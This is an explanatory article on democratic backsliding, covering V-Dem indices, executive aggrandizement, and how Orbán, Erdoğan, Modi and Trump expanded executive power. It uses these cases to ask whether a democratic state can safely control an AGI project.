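# Democratic backsliding and the risk of a state-controlled AGI

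## What are democratic backsliding and state control of AGI?

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of a country's democratic institutions by the people who hold office there, usually step by step and through legal procedures. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Backsliding matters to the dispute over who should own or direct the most advanced AI. Some people want a democratic government to do it, because an elected government answers to voters, while a company answers to its owners. That reasoning depends on the government continuing to answer to voters, which it does less and less as democracy backslides.

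### Two kinds of democracy

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, distinguishes electoral from liberal democracy. A country is an electoral democracy when it holds free, fair and recurring elections, the winners actually govern, all adults can vote, and parties can compete on reasonably equal terms in speech, media and association. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that restrain the executive, and a rule of law that protects everyone's civil liberties equally. A leader can destroy these restraints and protections while elections continue much as before.

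Political scientists call a country's place on this scale its regime type. Nord and colleagues place two kinds of autocracy below the two kinds of democracy. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough to be meaningful, and closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive. They classified the United States as an electoral democracy and Hungary, India and Turkey as electoral autocracies as of the end of 2025. A related term, competitive authoritarianism, describes a regime that holds real elections but gives the government so large an advantage that the country is no longer a democracy. Democratic breakdown occurs when a country falls below the minimum standard for a democracy. A democratic U-turn is a period of backsliding that stops and is followed by recovery.

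### From coups to executive aggrandizement

Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, defines backsliding as any state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy. Because this definition covers actions by generals as well as presidents, she divides backsliding into six varieties and asks which are common.

Three of them had become rarer by the time she wrote. The classic coup, in which soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the government, had declined sharply since the 1960s. So had the executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution in one stroke. Bermeo counts five in the 1990s, and only one in a democracy, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Blatant fraud on polling day had also declined. Incumbents had moved to quieter methods, used months or years before the vote, such as keeping rivals off the ballot, packing electoral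 commissions or spending public money on their own campaigns. Most successful coups now came with a promise to restore democracy soon, which the plotters rarely kept.

The form of democratic backsliding that matters most for AGI is executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader removes checks on their own power one at a time, without a coup. Its distinguishing feature, according to Bermeo, is that each change either goes to some kind of vote or comes as a legal decree from a freely elected official. The leader can therefore present every step as the will of the people, and that claim may be partly true.

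Ecuador under Rafael Correa is one of Bermeo's examples. In 2007 Correa asked voters to approve elections for a constitutional assembly, and 82 percent did. The assembly sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its lawmaking. A new constitution passed with 64 percent of the vote in 2008. Correa then changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats, and made journalists legally liable for information that officials judged untrue or out of context. By 2013 his party held 73 percent of the seats in the legislature, and its nearest rival held under 9 percent. In December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits. All this happened without military force, and Correa's programmes had meanwhile greatly reduced poverty. A leader can weaken democracy without setting out to end it. Correa's three elected predecessors had all lost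 office early, under pressure from the press, street protests, legislators and judges, and Bermeo reads his changes as a predictable reaction to that history.

This makes the process hard to resist. As Bermeo points out, established democracies often rewrite their election and media laws, so a critic has to prove that an ordinary-looking bill has a bad purpose. The institution under attack may also be hard to defend, such as a court that shields corrupt politicians. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021), which draws on sixteen cases, treats the slowness itself as one of the causes of backsliding, because a series of small abuses divides and disorients the opposition.

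Bermeo finds some comfort in how slowly backsliding happens. Piecemeal change leaves part of the old system standing, and while some electoral competition survives, the opposition can regain power. After mass protests and defeats in local elections, Correa announced that he would not run in 2017. The danger on this account is entrenchment, meaning changes that make a leader or party very hard to remove by elections or law. The outcome depends on whether entrenchment happens before the next real chance to vote the leader out, so any tool that speeds up entrenchment makes the usual slowness of backsliding less reassuring.

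### How researchers measure it, and why the date comes late

The most widely cited number in this field is the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), a score from 0 to 1 that the V-Dem Institute publishes for nearly every country. It relies on expert judgement because most of the facts that matter aren't written down. Anyone can look up whether a legislature has the right to investigate the president, but the V-Dem Institute's *V-Dem Methodology* explains that judging how far it does so requires someone who knows the country. The institute typically gathers answers from five such people for each country and year. About 85 percent are academics, and about two thirds are citizens or residents of the country they rate, according to Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*.

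One expert may give a country 3 out of 4 where another would give it 2. A statistical model therefore treats the ratings as imperfect measures of an underlying value, and estimates how reliable each expert is and how strictly each one uses the scale. Experts can be compared because some rate several countries, and because experts also rate the same invented cases. The model gives more weight to the more reliable experts, and produces a best estimate and a range containing 68 percent of the probability.

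Coppedge and colleagues then combine the estimates in stages. The Electoral Democracy Index, E, has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials (o), clean elections (c), freedom of association (a), suffrage (s) and freedom of expression (x).

E = ½ (o × c × a × s × x) + ½ (o/8 + c/4 + a/4 + s/8 + x/4)

In the multiplied half, a very low score on one part sharply lowers the total, since the right to vote is worth little if the count is fraudulent. In the averaged half, a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. The liberal component, L, is the average of three scores: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. The final index combines L with the electoral score.

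LDI = 0.25 E^1.585 + 0.25 L + 0.5 (E^1.585 × L)

The exponent was chosen so that a country with E at 0.5, roughly the minimum for an electoral democracy, and a perfect L scores exactly 0.5.

Executive aggrandizement can lower a country's LDI even if the way it runs elections doesn't change. Suppose a country's E is 0.8 and its three liberal scores are all 0.9, so its LDI is about 0.72. If its leader halves the constraints from the courts and the legislature, to 0.45 each, and changes nothing else, L falls to 0.6 and the LDI to about 0.54.

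Dating the decline is harder. Nord and colleagues look for yearly changes of more than 0.01 in the electoral index, and declare an episode of "autocratization" (their word for any move away from democracy) only once these add up to more than 0.1. They then back-date the start to the year when the slide began in earnest. The high threshold is meant to avoid false alarms from noisy data, but it also delays detection. A country that lost 0.02 a year would be listed only in its sixth year, with the start of its episode back-dated to the first. Ten of the 44 countries that Nord and colleagues count as autocratizing in 2025 were new to that year's edition. The method also uses only the electoral index, so an attack on the courts and legislature that spared speech, association and elections would lower the LDI without counting as an episode.

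Democratic breakdown is no easier to measure. The best estimate for the end of 2025 is 87 democracies in the world, but 21 countries are so close to the threshold that the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. These lists show a sudden collapse within a year, but they can lag years behind a slow, legal decline, so a government that consulted them before starting a state AGI project could miss a decline already under way.

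### AGI and the forms of state control

Definitions of AGI differ. *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) defines it as AI that performs at the level of the median human across every cognitive task. In February 2024, the paper judged existing systems to be far from AGI on every criterion except perhaps language. That judgement is out of date. At the end of 2026, the best systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they produce new mathematics, though they still make some mistakes that few people would.

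Lazar and Pascal also argue for public control on mainly democratic grounds. They argue that AGI would reshape everyone's life, so everyone should have a say in whether and how anyone builds it, and that a company's board cannot represent the public even if it means well. They expect investors to set the agenda when billions of dollars are at stake. They want deep democratic oversight and a strong public counterpart to private research, an AI "public option". This falls well short of nationalization, the transfer of a company or project into state ownership.

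State control, in the broad sense, is a government's power to decide how people build and use an AI system, through ownership, command or contract. The degree of control can vary.

The mildest form of state control is rules and licences. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

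Contracts give a government the leverage of a large customer. In 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An ownership stake can give a government more influence, through votes and a say in the company's decisions. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI firms, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026). A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) described a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for the government to receive 5 percent of each firm.

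In an emergency, a government may give a private firm direct orders. The United States can do this under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Trump used in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. The most complete form of state control is a state-run project, usually modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project. A US congressional commission on China proposed such a project for AGI in 2024. In October 2026, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* called for the government to take over the existing firms, which the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes.

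This ranking by strength is rough, since a 5 percent stake without votes may give a president less influence than a contract that a company depends on. State control of any strength also leaves room for capture, in which a leader gains personal control over a body or company that ought to be independent.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the worry about backsliding and state control runs as follows.

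1. A state AGI project passes to whoever next wins office. Armies and tax records do, and so would an AI project under executive command, unless something in its legal or technical design prevented it. The question that tests this premise is how a leader could capture such a project, and what could stop it.
2. That person may be a would-be autocrat. How likely this is depends on how elected leaders concentrated power in Hungary, India and Turkey, on what still checks an American president, and on how often established democracies break down and recover.
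3. AGI would help such a person stay in office. The tests here are what backsliding governments have already done with surveillance and data systems, and what AGI could do for a leader that earlier tools could not.
4. So the fact that a country is a democracy today is not enough to justify state control. How much this counts against state control turns on whether private ownership would keep AGI out of the same leader's hands, and on when state control is the riskier of the two.

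The argument shows only that we can't assume a government can safely control AGI just because it is democratic. State control could still be the best available option. The word "may" in the second premise also needs a probability estimate, because a 1% chance of a would-be autocrat calls for different policies than a 20% chance.

An obvious objection is that democracies already hand armies, police forces and intelligence services to whoever wins, and few people conclude that the state should not have them. An argument specific to AGI therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that AGI would make entrenchment much easier than those older instruments do. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) gives a reason to take this premise seriously. It warns that AGI could entrench authoritarian practices by giving states unprecedented means of surveillance and control. But it also describes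 an opposite danger, in which AGI spreads to companies and other private actors until governments lose the legitimacy and the capacity to govern them. Anyone who treats the first danger as a reason to keep AGI away from the state must also consider the second.

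## How did elected leaders in Hungary, India and Turkey concentrate power?

Viktor Orbán in Hungary, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and Narendra Modi in India all won power in competitive elections, and each then weakened institutions that could restrain him. Orbán had enough seats in parliament to rewrite the constitution without opposition votes. Erdoğan won two referendums and ruled for two years under a state of emergency, while Modi has mostly used powers that Indian governments already had. All three countries are well-known cases of democratic decline, so they can show how an elected leader concentrates power but not how often it happens.

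Hungary's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from about 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2025, and India's fell from about 0.57 in 2008 to 0.26 in 2025. Turkey scored 0.11 in 2025. Nord and colleagues give starting scores only for ongoing declines, so they give none for Turkey, whose decline they consider finished because it ended in a stable autocracy.

### Autocratic legalism

Kim Lane Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) describes the method that such leaders share. Scheppele, a Princeton scholar of constitutions, applies the term to leaders who use an election victory and a series of legal changes to remove the limits on their own power. Autocratic legalism is one way to achieve executive aggrandizement. Javier Corrales had coined the phrase to describe Hugo Chávez's Venezuela, where the government passed new laws, distorted the meaning of old ones and left inconvenient ones unenforced.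 Scheppele focuses mainly on the new laws.

Her warning sign is a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check the leader, even when the leader cites an election victory to justify it. The attack can be hard to spot because each step may look ordinary. Erdoğan, for instance, added judges to Turkey's Constitutional Court while also letting individuals bring complaints to it, and the extra work was a respectable reason for more judges. Orbán did the same in Hungary a year later, and in both countries critics disagreed about whether the government was packing the court or strengthening it.

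The theory depends on knowing a leader's aims, which often become clear only late. Scheppele accepts that Erdoğan governed for years before his constitutional plans were clear. She also wrote that leaders of this type avoid states of emergency and rarely jail opponents for long. Turkey was already an exception when her essay appeared, and Hungary's government later ruled by decree for most of six years. But both governments turned to emergency powers only after about a decade in office, which fits her narrower claim that such leaders don't use them as a first resort.

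### Hungary

In April 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68 percent of the seats with 53 percent of the vote, because a 1989 election law favoured the largest party. Under the same law, the Socialists had won 54 percent of the seats with 33 percent of the vote in 1994, and they held 72 percent together with their coalition partner. Changing the constitution took a single two-thirds vote in a one-chamber parliament, so the coalition had enough seats to do it. To calm fears, it added a rule that a completely new constitution would need a four-fifths vote.

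As Scheppele recounts in *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022), Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to repeal the four-fifths rule, which nothing protected, and amended the constitution twelve times in its first year. It then drafted a new constitution behind closed doors, gave parliament nine days to debate it, and passed it in April 2011 without opposition votes. A governing party could likewise repeal any legal safeguard on a state AGI project if it had the required majority.

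**The courts.** Fidesz began with the Constitutional Court, which could strike down its laws. In 2010 it changed the rules so that the governing party could nominate judges without the opposition's agreement, and it barred the court from reviewing most budget and tax laws. In 2011 it enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. Scheppele estimates that capturing the court still took three years.

Fidesz quickly replaced many leaders of Hungary's ordinary courts by lowering the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. Because the most senior judges held the leadership posts, nearly half of the lower-court presidencies opened up at once. The Constitutional Court struck the measure down in July 2012, and the European Union's Court of Justice ruled against it that November, but by then the government had filled many of the vacancies.

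Hungary's parliament took the decisive step against the Constitutional Court on 11 March 2013, when it adopted the Fourth Amendment. According to *Main concerns regarding the 4th Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013), the amendment voided the court's decisions from before the new constitution and added provisions to the constitution that the court had already found unconstitutional. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, called this unacceptable.

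The Hungarian government's *Background Document on the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law* says that parliament had to put part of the constitution's "transitional provisions" into the main text because the court had annulled that part on technical grounds in December 2012. This explains some of the amendment, but not the clauses on homelessness and student contracts, which revived rules that the court had struck out of ordinary laws.

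Hungary's new constitution cut parliament to 199 seats, a popular change that required new electoral districts. The government drew them in private and put the boundaries into Law CCIII of 2011, which only a two-thirds vote could amend. Districts ranged from about 60,000 to 90,000 voters, and the larger ones were mostly in areas that favoured the left. One study found that if Fidesz and the left won equal votes nationally, Fidesz would win ten more seats.

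Fidesz also abolished the second round of voting in the districts, which had let opponents of the leading candidate unite behind the runner-up. The candidate with the most votes now won outright, however small their share. In 2014, against a divided opposition, Fidesz won 91 percent of the districts with 45 percent of the vote.

A less visible change affected the 93 seats that parties win through national lists. Suppose a candidate of party X gets 400 votes in a district and a candidate of party Y gets 200. Y's 200 losing votes go to its national list as partial compensation, as they did under the old rules. The new rules also give X's list its 199 surplus votes, because X needed only 201 to win. This "winner compensation" gave Fidesz six extra seats in 2014, five in 2018 and six in 2022. Fidesz had exactly the two-thirds it needed to amend the constitution in 2014 and 2018, and fewer than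 six seats to spare in 2022, so it would have fallen short each time without this rule.

Fidesz kept changing the election rules as the opposition adapted. Small parties could avoid running against each other by dividing the districts among themselves, so in 2020 parliament required any party with a national list to run candidates in at least 71 of the 106 districts, up from 27. Six opposition parties responded by merging their lists. In November 2021 parliament allowed people to register as voters in districts where they did not live, and about 157,000 did so. The effect on seats is unknown because officials counted these ballots together with those of Hungarians voting abroad.

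Hungary's election rules reward whichever party is largest. In April 2026 that was the opposition party Tisza, which defeated Orbán and took 71 percent of the seats, according to Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026). Scheppele's 2022 conclusion that Orbán could stay in power indefinitely as long as he controlled the rules was therefore too strong.

**Long terms for loyal officials.** Fidesz also prepared for a possible election defeat. *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele, 2012) describes how the new order let the party place its people in long-term posts with a veto over future governments. Constitutional judges got twelve-year terms, and the chief prosecutor and the head of the courts' administration got nine. A three-member Budget Council could veto a budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed one by the end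 of March. In June 2026, two months after Orbán's defeat, *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (Szelényi, 2026) found many of his officials still in place, including the president.

**Parliament and civil society.** The Hungarian government's two-thirds majority left the opposition with little influence in parliament, and the government weakened it further. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, describes large bills passed at speed, major last-minute amendments and disproportionate fines on opposition members. A 2017 law required organisations with foreign funding to register as foreign-funded, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2020. In 2023 parliament created a Sovereignty Protection Office with powers to investigate groups it suspected of serving foreign interests. By then, owners friendly to the government had bought much of the press.

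**Rule by decree.** On 11 March 2020 Hungary's government declared a "state of danger" over the coronavirus. Under the constitution, only the government could declare or end one. On 30 March parliament passed Act XII of 2020, which, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2022), let the government rule by decree with no expiry date. The government ended the state of danger that June and declared another in November. When the pandemic faded, it cited the war in Ukraine as grounds for a state of danger.

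By 2025 Hungary's government had issued more than 1,000 emergency decrees, which set aside parts of over 200 laws for varying periods. The constitution allowed such decrees only to deal with the emergency, but Horváth (2025) found more than a hundred with no discernible connection to the pandemic or the war. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) notes that Orbán governed by emergency decree for a whole four-year term, and that at least 160 decrees were still in force when he lost the election. Parliament already passed whatever he wanted, but the decrees let him avoid debate and delay.

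### Turkey

Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) won the 2002 election with 34 percent of the vote and about two thirds of the seats, because most of its rivals fell below the 10 percent threshold for winning seats. Many democrats disliked the institutions that restrained the AKP in its early years. The army had forced out four governments since 1960, and the Constitutional Court had often banned parties. In 2008 six of the court's eleven judges voted to ban the AKP, one short of the seven required.

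The constitutional amendments that Erdoğan put to a referendum on 12 September 2010 had a serious democratic case behind them. They allowed civilian courts to try soldiers and gave individuals the right to take complaints to the Constitutional Court. The European Commission welcomed them as a step in the right direction. They also enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 regular members to 17, and the council that appoints and disciplines judges from 7 to 22. All 26 articles went to a single vote, so voters could not approve the new rights without also approving the larger court and council. The amendments passed with 58 percent of the vote.

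Followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, then an ally of Erdoğan, gained much influence in the courts and the police. The alliance collapsed in December 2013, when prosecutors opened corruption cases that reached the families of ministers. The government reassigned thousands of police officers, and in February 2014 parliament passed a law giving the justice minister more power over the council of judges. The Constitutional Court annulled parts of the law two months later, but the ruling was not retroactive, so it did not reinstate the council staff the law had removed.

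Erdoğan became president in August 2014, in the first direct election for the office. In June 2015 the AKP lost its majority in parliament, partly because a Kurdish-led party, the HDP, had passed the threshold for winning seats. The AKP regained its majority in a repeat election that November. In May 2016 parliament lifted the immunity of members who faced criminal investigations. That November, under emergency rule, police arrested the HDP's leaders, including Selahattin Demirtaş, who was still in prison nine years later.

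Between those two events, on 15 July 2016, part of the army attempted a coup, and about 250 people died resisting it. The government blamed Gülen's followers and declared a state of emergency, as the constitution allowed. The emergency lasted two years, during which the cabinet, chaired by Erdoğan, could issue decrees with the force of law.

Many of these decrees included long lists of people who lost their jobs immediately, without a hearing, and could not work for the state again. The government used the decrees to dismiss more than 125,000 public employees, including teachers, police officers and soldiers, and to close over a thousand associations and foundations. The judges' council separately dismissed about 4,000 judges and prosecutors. The coup attempt was real and the state had reason to act against those behind it, but the purge went far beyond anyone who could have taken part. A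 commission set up in 2017 to review the measures received about 127,000 applications and granted about 18,000.

Turkey's Constitutional Court could have limited the emergency decrees. In 1991 it had ruled that it could check whether such a decree really concerned the emergency. In October 2016, after two of its members were arrested, it reversed that position and declined to review the decrees at all.

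During the state of emergency, Erdoğan proposed replacing the parliamentary system with a presidential one. The bill received 339 votes in parliament, more than the 330 needed to hold a referendum but fewer than the 367 needed to become law without one. On 16 April 2017, 51.4 percent of voters approved it. The state had favoured the Yes side during the campaign, and the electoral board decided during the count to accept ballots without an official stamp.

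Turkey's 2017 constitutional amendments abolished the office of prime minister. They let the president lead a party while in office, appoint ministers without parliament's approval and issue decrees on executive matters. They also cut the judges' council to 13 members. The president appoints four directly, and the justice minister and the minister's deputy hold two more seats. Parliament elects the other seven, so a president whose party controls parliament can shape the whole council.

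Turkey's Constitutional Court still ruled against the government at times, but other courts began to ignore its rulings. In 2023 it twice ordered the release of Can Atalay, a lawyer who had been elected to parliament while in prison. The Court of Cassation, the highest court for criminal appeals, refused to comply and filed a criminal complaint against the judges who had ruled for him. Parliament removed Atalay from his seat in January 2024. The government no longer needed to control every judge on the Constitutional Court, since it could rely on others to disobey the court's rulings.

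**The arrest of Ekrem İmamoğlu.** The opposition could still win in Turkey's cities. İmamoğlu, of the Republican People's Party (CHP), won Istanbul in March 2019 by about 13,000 votes. The electoral board annulled the result, and he won the repeat election by about 800,000. He won again in 2024 and became Erdoğan's strongest likely opponent for the next presidential election, due by 2028.

On 18 March 2025 Istanbul University cancelled the degree İmamoğlu needed to run for president. Police detained him the next morning, and on 23 March a court jailed him pending trial on corruption charges, which he denies. The CHP held its presidential primary the same day, with İmamoğlu as the only candidate, and opened the vote to the public. By the party's count, about 15 million people voted. Large protests followed, and police detained nearly 1,900 people in just over a week.

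Since 2016 Turkey's interior ministry has been able to replace mayors accused of terrorism with its own appointees, and it had done so in most of the municipalities that Kurdish politicians won in 2014. It did not do so in Istanbul. The court jailed İmamoğlu over corruption allegations alone, so the city's council could elect an acting mayor from his party, the CHP. The pressure continued in September 2025, when a court removed the CHP's leadership in Istanbul. In November prosecutors charged İmamoğlu and about 400 others, seeking up to 2,352 years in prison for him. The trial opened in March 2026.

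### India

Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office in May 2014 with 31 percent of the vote and 282 of the 543 seats in the lower house. A constitutional amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, which the BJP has never had on its own, so India still has its constitution of 1950. De Sa e Silva's *Autocratic Legalism 2.0* summarises a project that tested Scheppele's ideas on India, Brazil and South Africa, including the assumption that elected leaders who concentrate power use the law systematically. India fits that assumption if using old laws counts as well as making new ones.

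Nord and colleagues date the start of India's decline to 2009, when a Congress-led coalition governed, so some of it came before Modi took office. They describe what followed as slow but systematic, with pressure on journalists, civil society and the opposition.

In August 2014 India's parliament voted almost unanimously for the first large institutional change under Modi, a constitutional amendment to replace the system in which senior judges choose new judges with a commission that included the law minister. The Supreme Court struck down the amendment in October 2015, ruling four to one that it damaged the independence of the courts. The government kept some influence by delaying appointments the judges recommended.

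**Investigative agencies.** In India, the Enforcement Directorate, which investigates money laundering, and the Central Bureau of Investigation both answer to the national government. In 2022 *The Indian Express* counted 121 prominent politicians whom the Directorate had investigated, arrested, raided or questioned since 2014. Of these, 115 belonged to the opposition. Under the previous government, the count was 26, of whom 14 belonged to the opposition.

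The government replies that the agencies follow the evidence and that politicians make up only about 3 percent of the Directorate's cases. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of those politicians came from the opposition. One innocent explanation is that parties in opposition nationally still run many states, where they handle public money. But the BJP ran many states too, so this can't fully explain the imbalance.

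An investigation can harm a politician even without a conviction. Under India's money-laundering law, a judge may grant bail only after finding reasonable grounds to believe that the accused is not guilty, which is very hard to show before a trial. In March 2025 the government told parliament that the Enforcement Directorate had brought 193 cases against politicians in ten years and won two convictions.

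The Directorate made its most striking arrests just before the 2024 election. In January it arrested Hemant Soren, who had just resigned as chief minister of Jharkhand, and in March it arrested Arvind Kejriwal, the sitting chief minister of Delhi. The Supreme Court released Kejriwal for three weeks to campaign and granted him bail in September. In 2023 a court in Gujarat had sentenced the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi to two years for defaming people named Modi. Two years is the shortest sentence that costs a member their seat, and Gandhi lost his within a day. The Supreme Court suspended his conviction that August, and he returned to parliament.

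In August 2025 India's government introduced an amendment that would remove any minister, chief minister or prime minister who spends 30 days in custody on a serious charge. It would apply to Modi too, but the national agencies answer to his government, so the risk falls mainly on the opposition's chief ministers.

The BJP, India's ruling party, had no majority in the upper house of parliament, but that house cannot block a "money bill", a bill that deals only with taxes and spending. In 2016 the government passed the law behind Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, as a money bill. In 2017 it did the same with changes that allowed electoral bonds, which let companies give money to parties anonymously. The BJP received about half of the money. The Supreme Court struck the bonds down in February 2024, after six years of donations.

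Scrutiny of ordinary bills weakened as well. PRS Legislative Research, an institute in Delhi, found that committees examined 71 percent of bills in the 2009–14 parliament, about a quarter in the next one and 16 percent in the 2019–24 parliament. In December 2023 the presiding officers suspended 146 opposition members who were demanding a statement on a security breach. With most of the opposition absent, parliament replaced the country's main criminal codes and changed how India chooses its election commissioners. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had put the chief justice on the selection panel until parliament passed its own law. The new law replaced the chief justice with a minister chosen by the prime minister, which gave the government two of the three votes.

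**Civil society.** India's government also tightened existing laws on foreign money and terrorism. From 2019 it could label individuals, not just organisations, as terrorists. From 2020 groups could no longer pass foreign grants on to smaller partners. Amnesty International stopped its work in India that September, after the authorities froze its bank accounts.

### Is India an "electoral autocracy"?

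In March 2021 the V-Dem Institute reclassified India as an electoral autocracy, and Nord and colleagues now date the change to 2017. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, accused democracy raters of hypocrisy and called them self-appointed custodians of the world. In 2022 Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora, of the prime minister's economic advisory council, published a more detailed reply. They argued that the ratings rest on the opinions of a few anonymous experts and implausibly put India near its level during the Emergency of 1975–77, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties, jailed opponents without trial and postponed elections.

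The comparison with the Emergency is a fair challenge to the index. Nord and colleagues find that democracy for the average person in South and Central Asia is back at its 1976 level, and they name India as the main cause. Anyone who accepts the index has to explain why India, where the opposition now campaigns, governs large states and wins elections, scores so close to its level during the Emergency, when opposition leaders were in prison.

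The complaint that V-Dem relies on a few anonymous experts is weaker, because V-Dem's statistical model allows for disagreement among them. India scored 0.38 on the electoral index in 2025, with a standard deviation of 0.046, while the minimum for a democracy is roughly 0.5. Ordinary disagreement is unlikely to produce a gap that large, though a bias shared by most of the experts could, and the model would not detect it.

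Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators write, in a commentary printed with the 2026 report, that the boundaries between regime types are arbitrary and that countries on either side of a boundary may be very similar. They stand by the data, so India's long fall on the index is better evidence than its current category.

India's 2024 election offers evidence both for and against calling the country an electoral autocracy. The BJP fell from 303 seats to 240, short of the 272 needed for a majority, and Modi kept office only with the help of smaller parties. Opinion polls and most commentators had expected a large victory. The result shows that Indian voters can punish a government and that the count was honest enough to record it. The contest may still have been unfair, since one chief minister campaigned on temporary release from jail and the tax authorities had frozen the Congress party's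 bank accounts weeks before voting began. Governments also sometimes suffer electoral losses under competitive authoritarianism, as Turkey's AKP did when it lost its majority in 2015 and Istanbul in 2019. Still, an electoral autocracy is a country whose elections are "not free or fair enough to be meaningful", and that is hard to reconcile with an election that forced the prime minister into a coalition.

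The dispute has since shifted to the voter rolls. In 2025 the Election Commission revised the rolls in the state of Bihar shortly before an election, and its first draft omitted about 6.5 million names. The commission attributed the omissions to deaths, moves and duplicate entries, while the opposition accused it of removing poor and Muslim voters. The Supreme Court ordered the commission to publish the omitted names and the reasons for omitting them.

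### The order of steps, their legality and the resistance

Orbán first targeted the bodies that could overrule him, within months of taking office. Erdoğan spent his first eight years mainly reducing the power of the army and of hostile judges, and much of that looked like democratic progress at the time. In India, an early attempt to change how judges are chosen failed, and the government had more success with agencies it already controlled. The order in which leaders act seems to depend on the size of their majority. A leader with two thirds of the seats can change the constitution at once, while one without them has to wait for a referendum or an emergency, or rely on existing powers.

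Nearly every step was legal when the leader took it, and several were popular. When courts did find a measure unlawful, they usually ruled after it had achieved its aim. By then, Hungary's judges had retired and India's parties had spent the anonymous donations. Such delays matter for state control of AGI because a court that takes months or years to rule is a weak check on a system that can act within hours. Modi also did not have to capture India's Enforcement Directorate, because it was already under the executive when he took office. A state AGI project might well be under the executive from the start too.

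The 2025 scores give a rough measure of how much resistance was left. The liberal component covers the courts, the legislature and civil liberties.

| Country | Electoral index | Liberal component | LDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| India | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Turkey | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Most of the gap between Turkey's and Hungary's scores on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) comes from Turkey's weaker courts and parliament. If Turkey kept its own electoral score but had Hungary's score on the liberal component, its LDI would be about 0.25 instead of 0.11. The state of emergency of 2016–18 is probably much of the reason, because no other episode in the three countries removed so many judges so quickly.

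Hungary's Constitutional Court resisted Orbán for about three years, and the European courts, which he could not staff, kept ruling against him throughout. India's Supreme Court has resisted for longer but unevenly. It struck down the electoral bonds but upheld the harsh bail rules in 2022 and the removal of Kashmir's autonomy in 2023. Turkey's Constitutional Court did not block the emergency decrees, and other courts ignored some of its later rulings. In all three countries, elections remained a check on leaders for longer than most of these courts did, especially where the opposition still governed cities or states and could show voters an alternative. That may be why İmamoğlu, Kejriwal and Soren, who each ran a large city or a state, were the ones arrested.

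## How far has presidential power grown in the United States, and what still checks it?

Donald Trump has more direct control over federal agencies than any president has had since the 1930s. He gained it partly by firing officials whom the law protected and then winning in court. The Republican-controlled Congress did little to restrain him. Courts blocked several of his larger claims to power, states kept control of elections, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026.

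Trump could not rewrite the constitution as Orbán did, because an amendment needs two thirds of each chamber of Congress and three quarters of the states. Like Modi, he has relied on existing powers, and he has asked the courts to read them broadly.

### The unitary executive theory

Article II of the US Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a president. According to the unitary executive theory, all of that power belongs to the president, so anyone else in the executive branch who uses it acts for the president and must answer to them. The practical test is usually whether the president can fire an official for disobeying. If not, that official holds executive power that the president doesn't control.

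People use the term "unitary executive theory" for claims of very different strength. Some defenders want the president to have the right to fire only the heads of agencies, while others would extend it to career staff. Some presidents have also claimed that they can act without Congress's permission, or refuse to spend money Congress has told them to spend. Those powers don't follow from the right to fire people, because a president could control every official and still have to carry out Congress's laws.

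Defenders of presidential control over agencies argue that it is more democratic. Voters don't elect the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, yet these commissioners write binding rules and take companies to court. The majority in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) relied on Alexander Hamilton's argument that a single executive lets voters see whom to blame. It also cited James Madison, who in 1789 described a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officer to the president and from the president to the public. The majority added that an agency outside the president's control often just becomes more obedient to Congress. The democratic case for state control of AGI uses much the same reasoning.

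Critics reply that the Constitution doesn't mention removing officials, apart from impeachment, and that its early interpreters disagreed about it. They add that Congress is elected too, and that it gave these agencies their powers on the understanding that presidents would not control them.

The harder problem for the theory is that some agencies hold powers that could help a president win the next election. One licenses broadcasters, and another enforces campaign finance rules. Presidential control makes the bureaucracy answer to voters only as long as elections stay fair, and a president who used these powers against rivals would make elections less fair.

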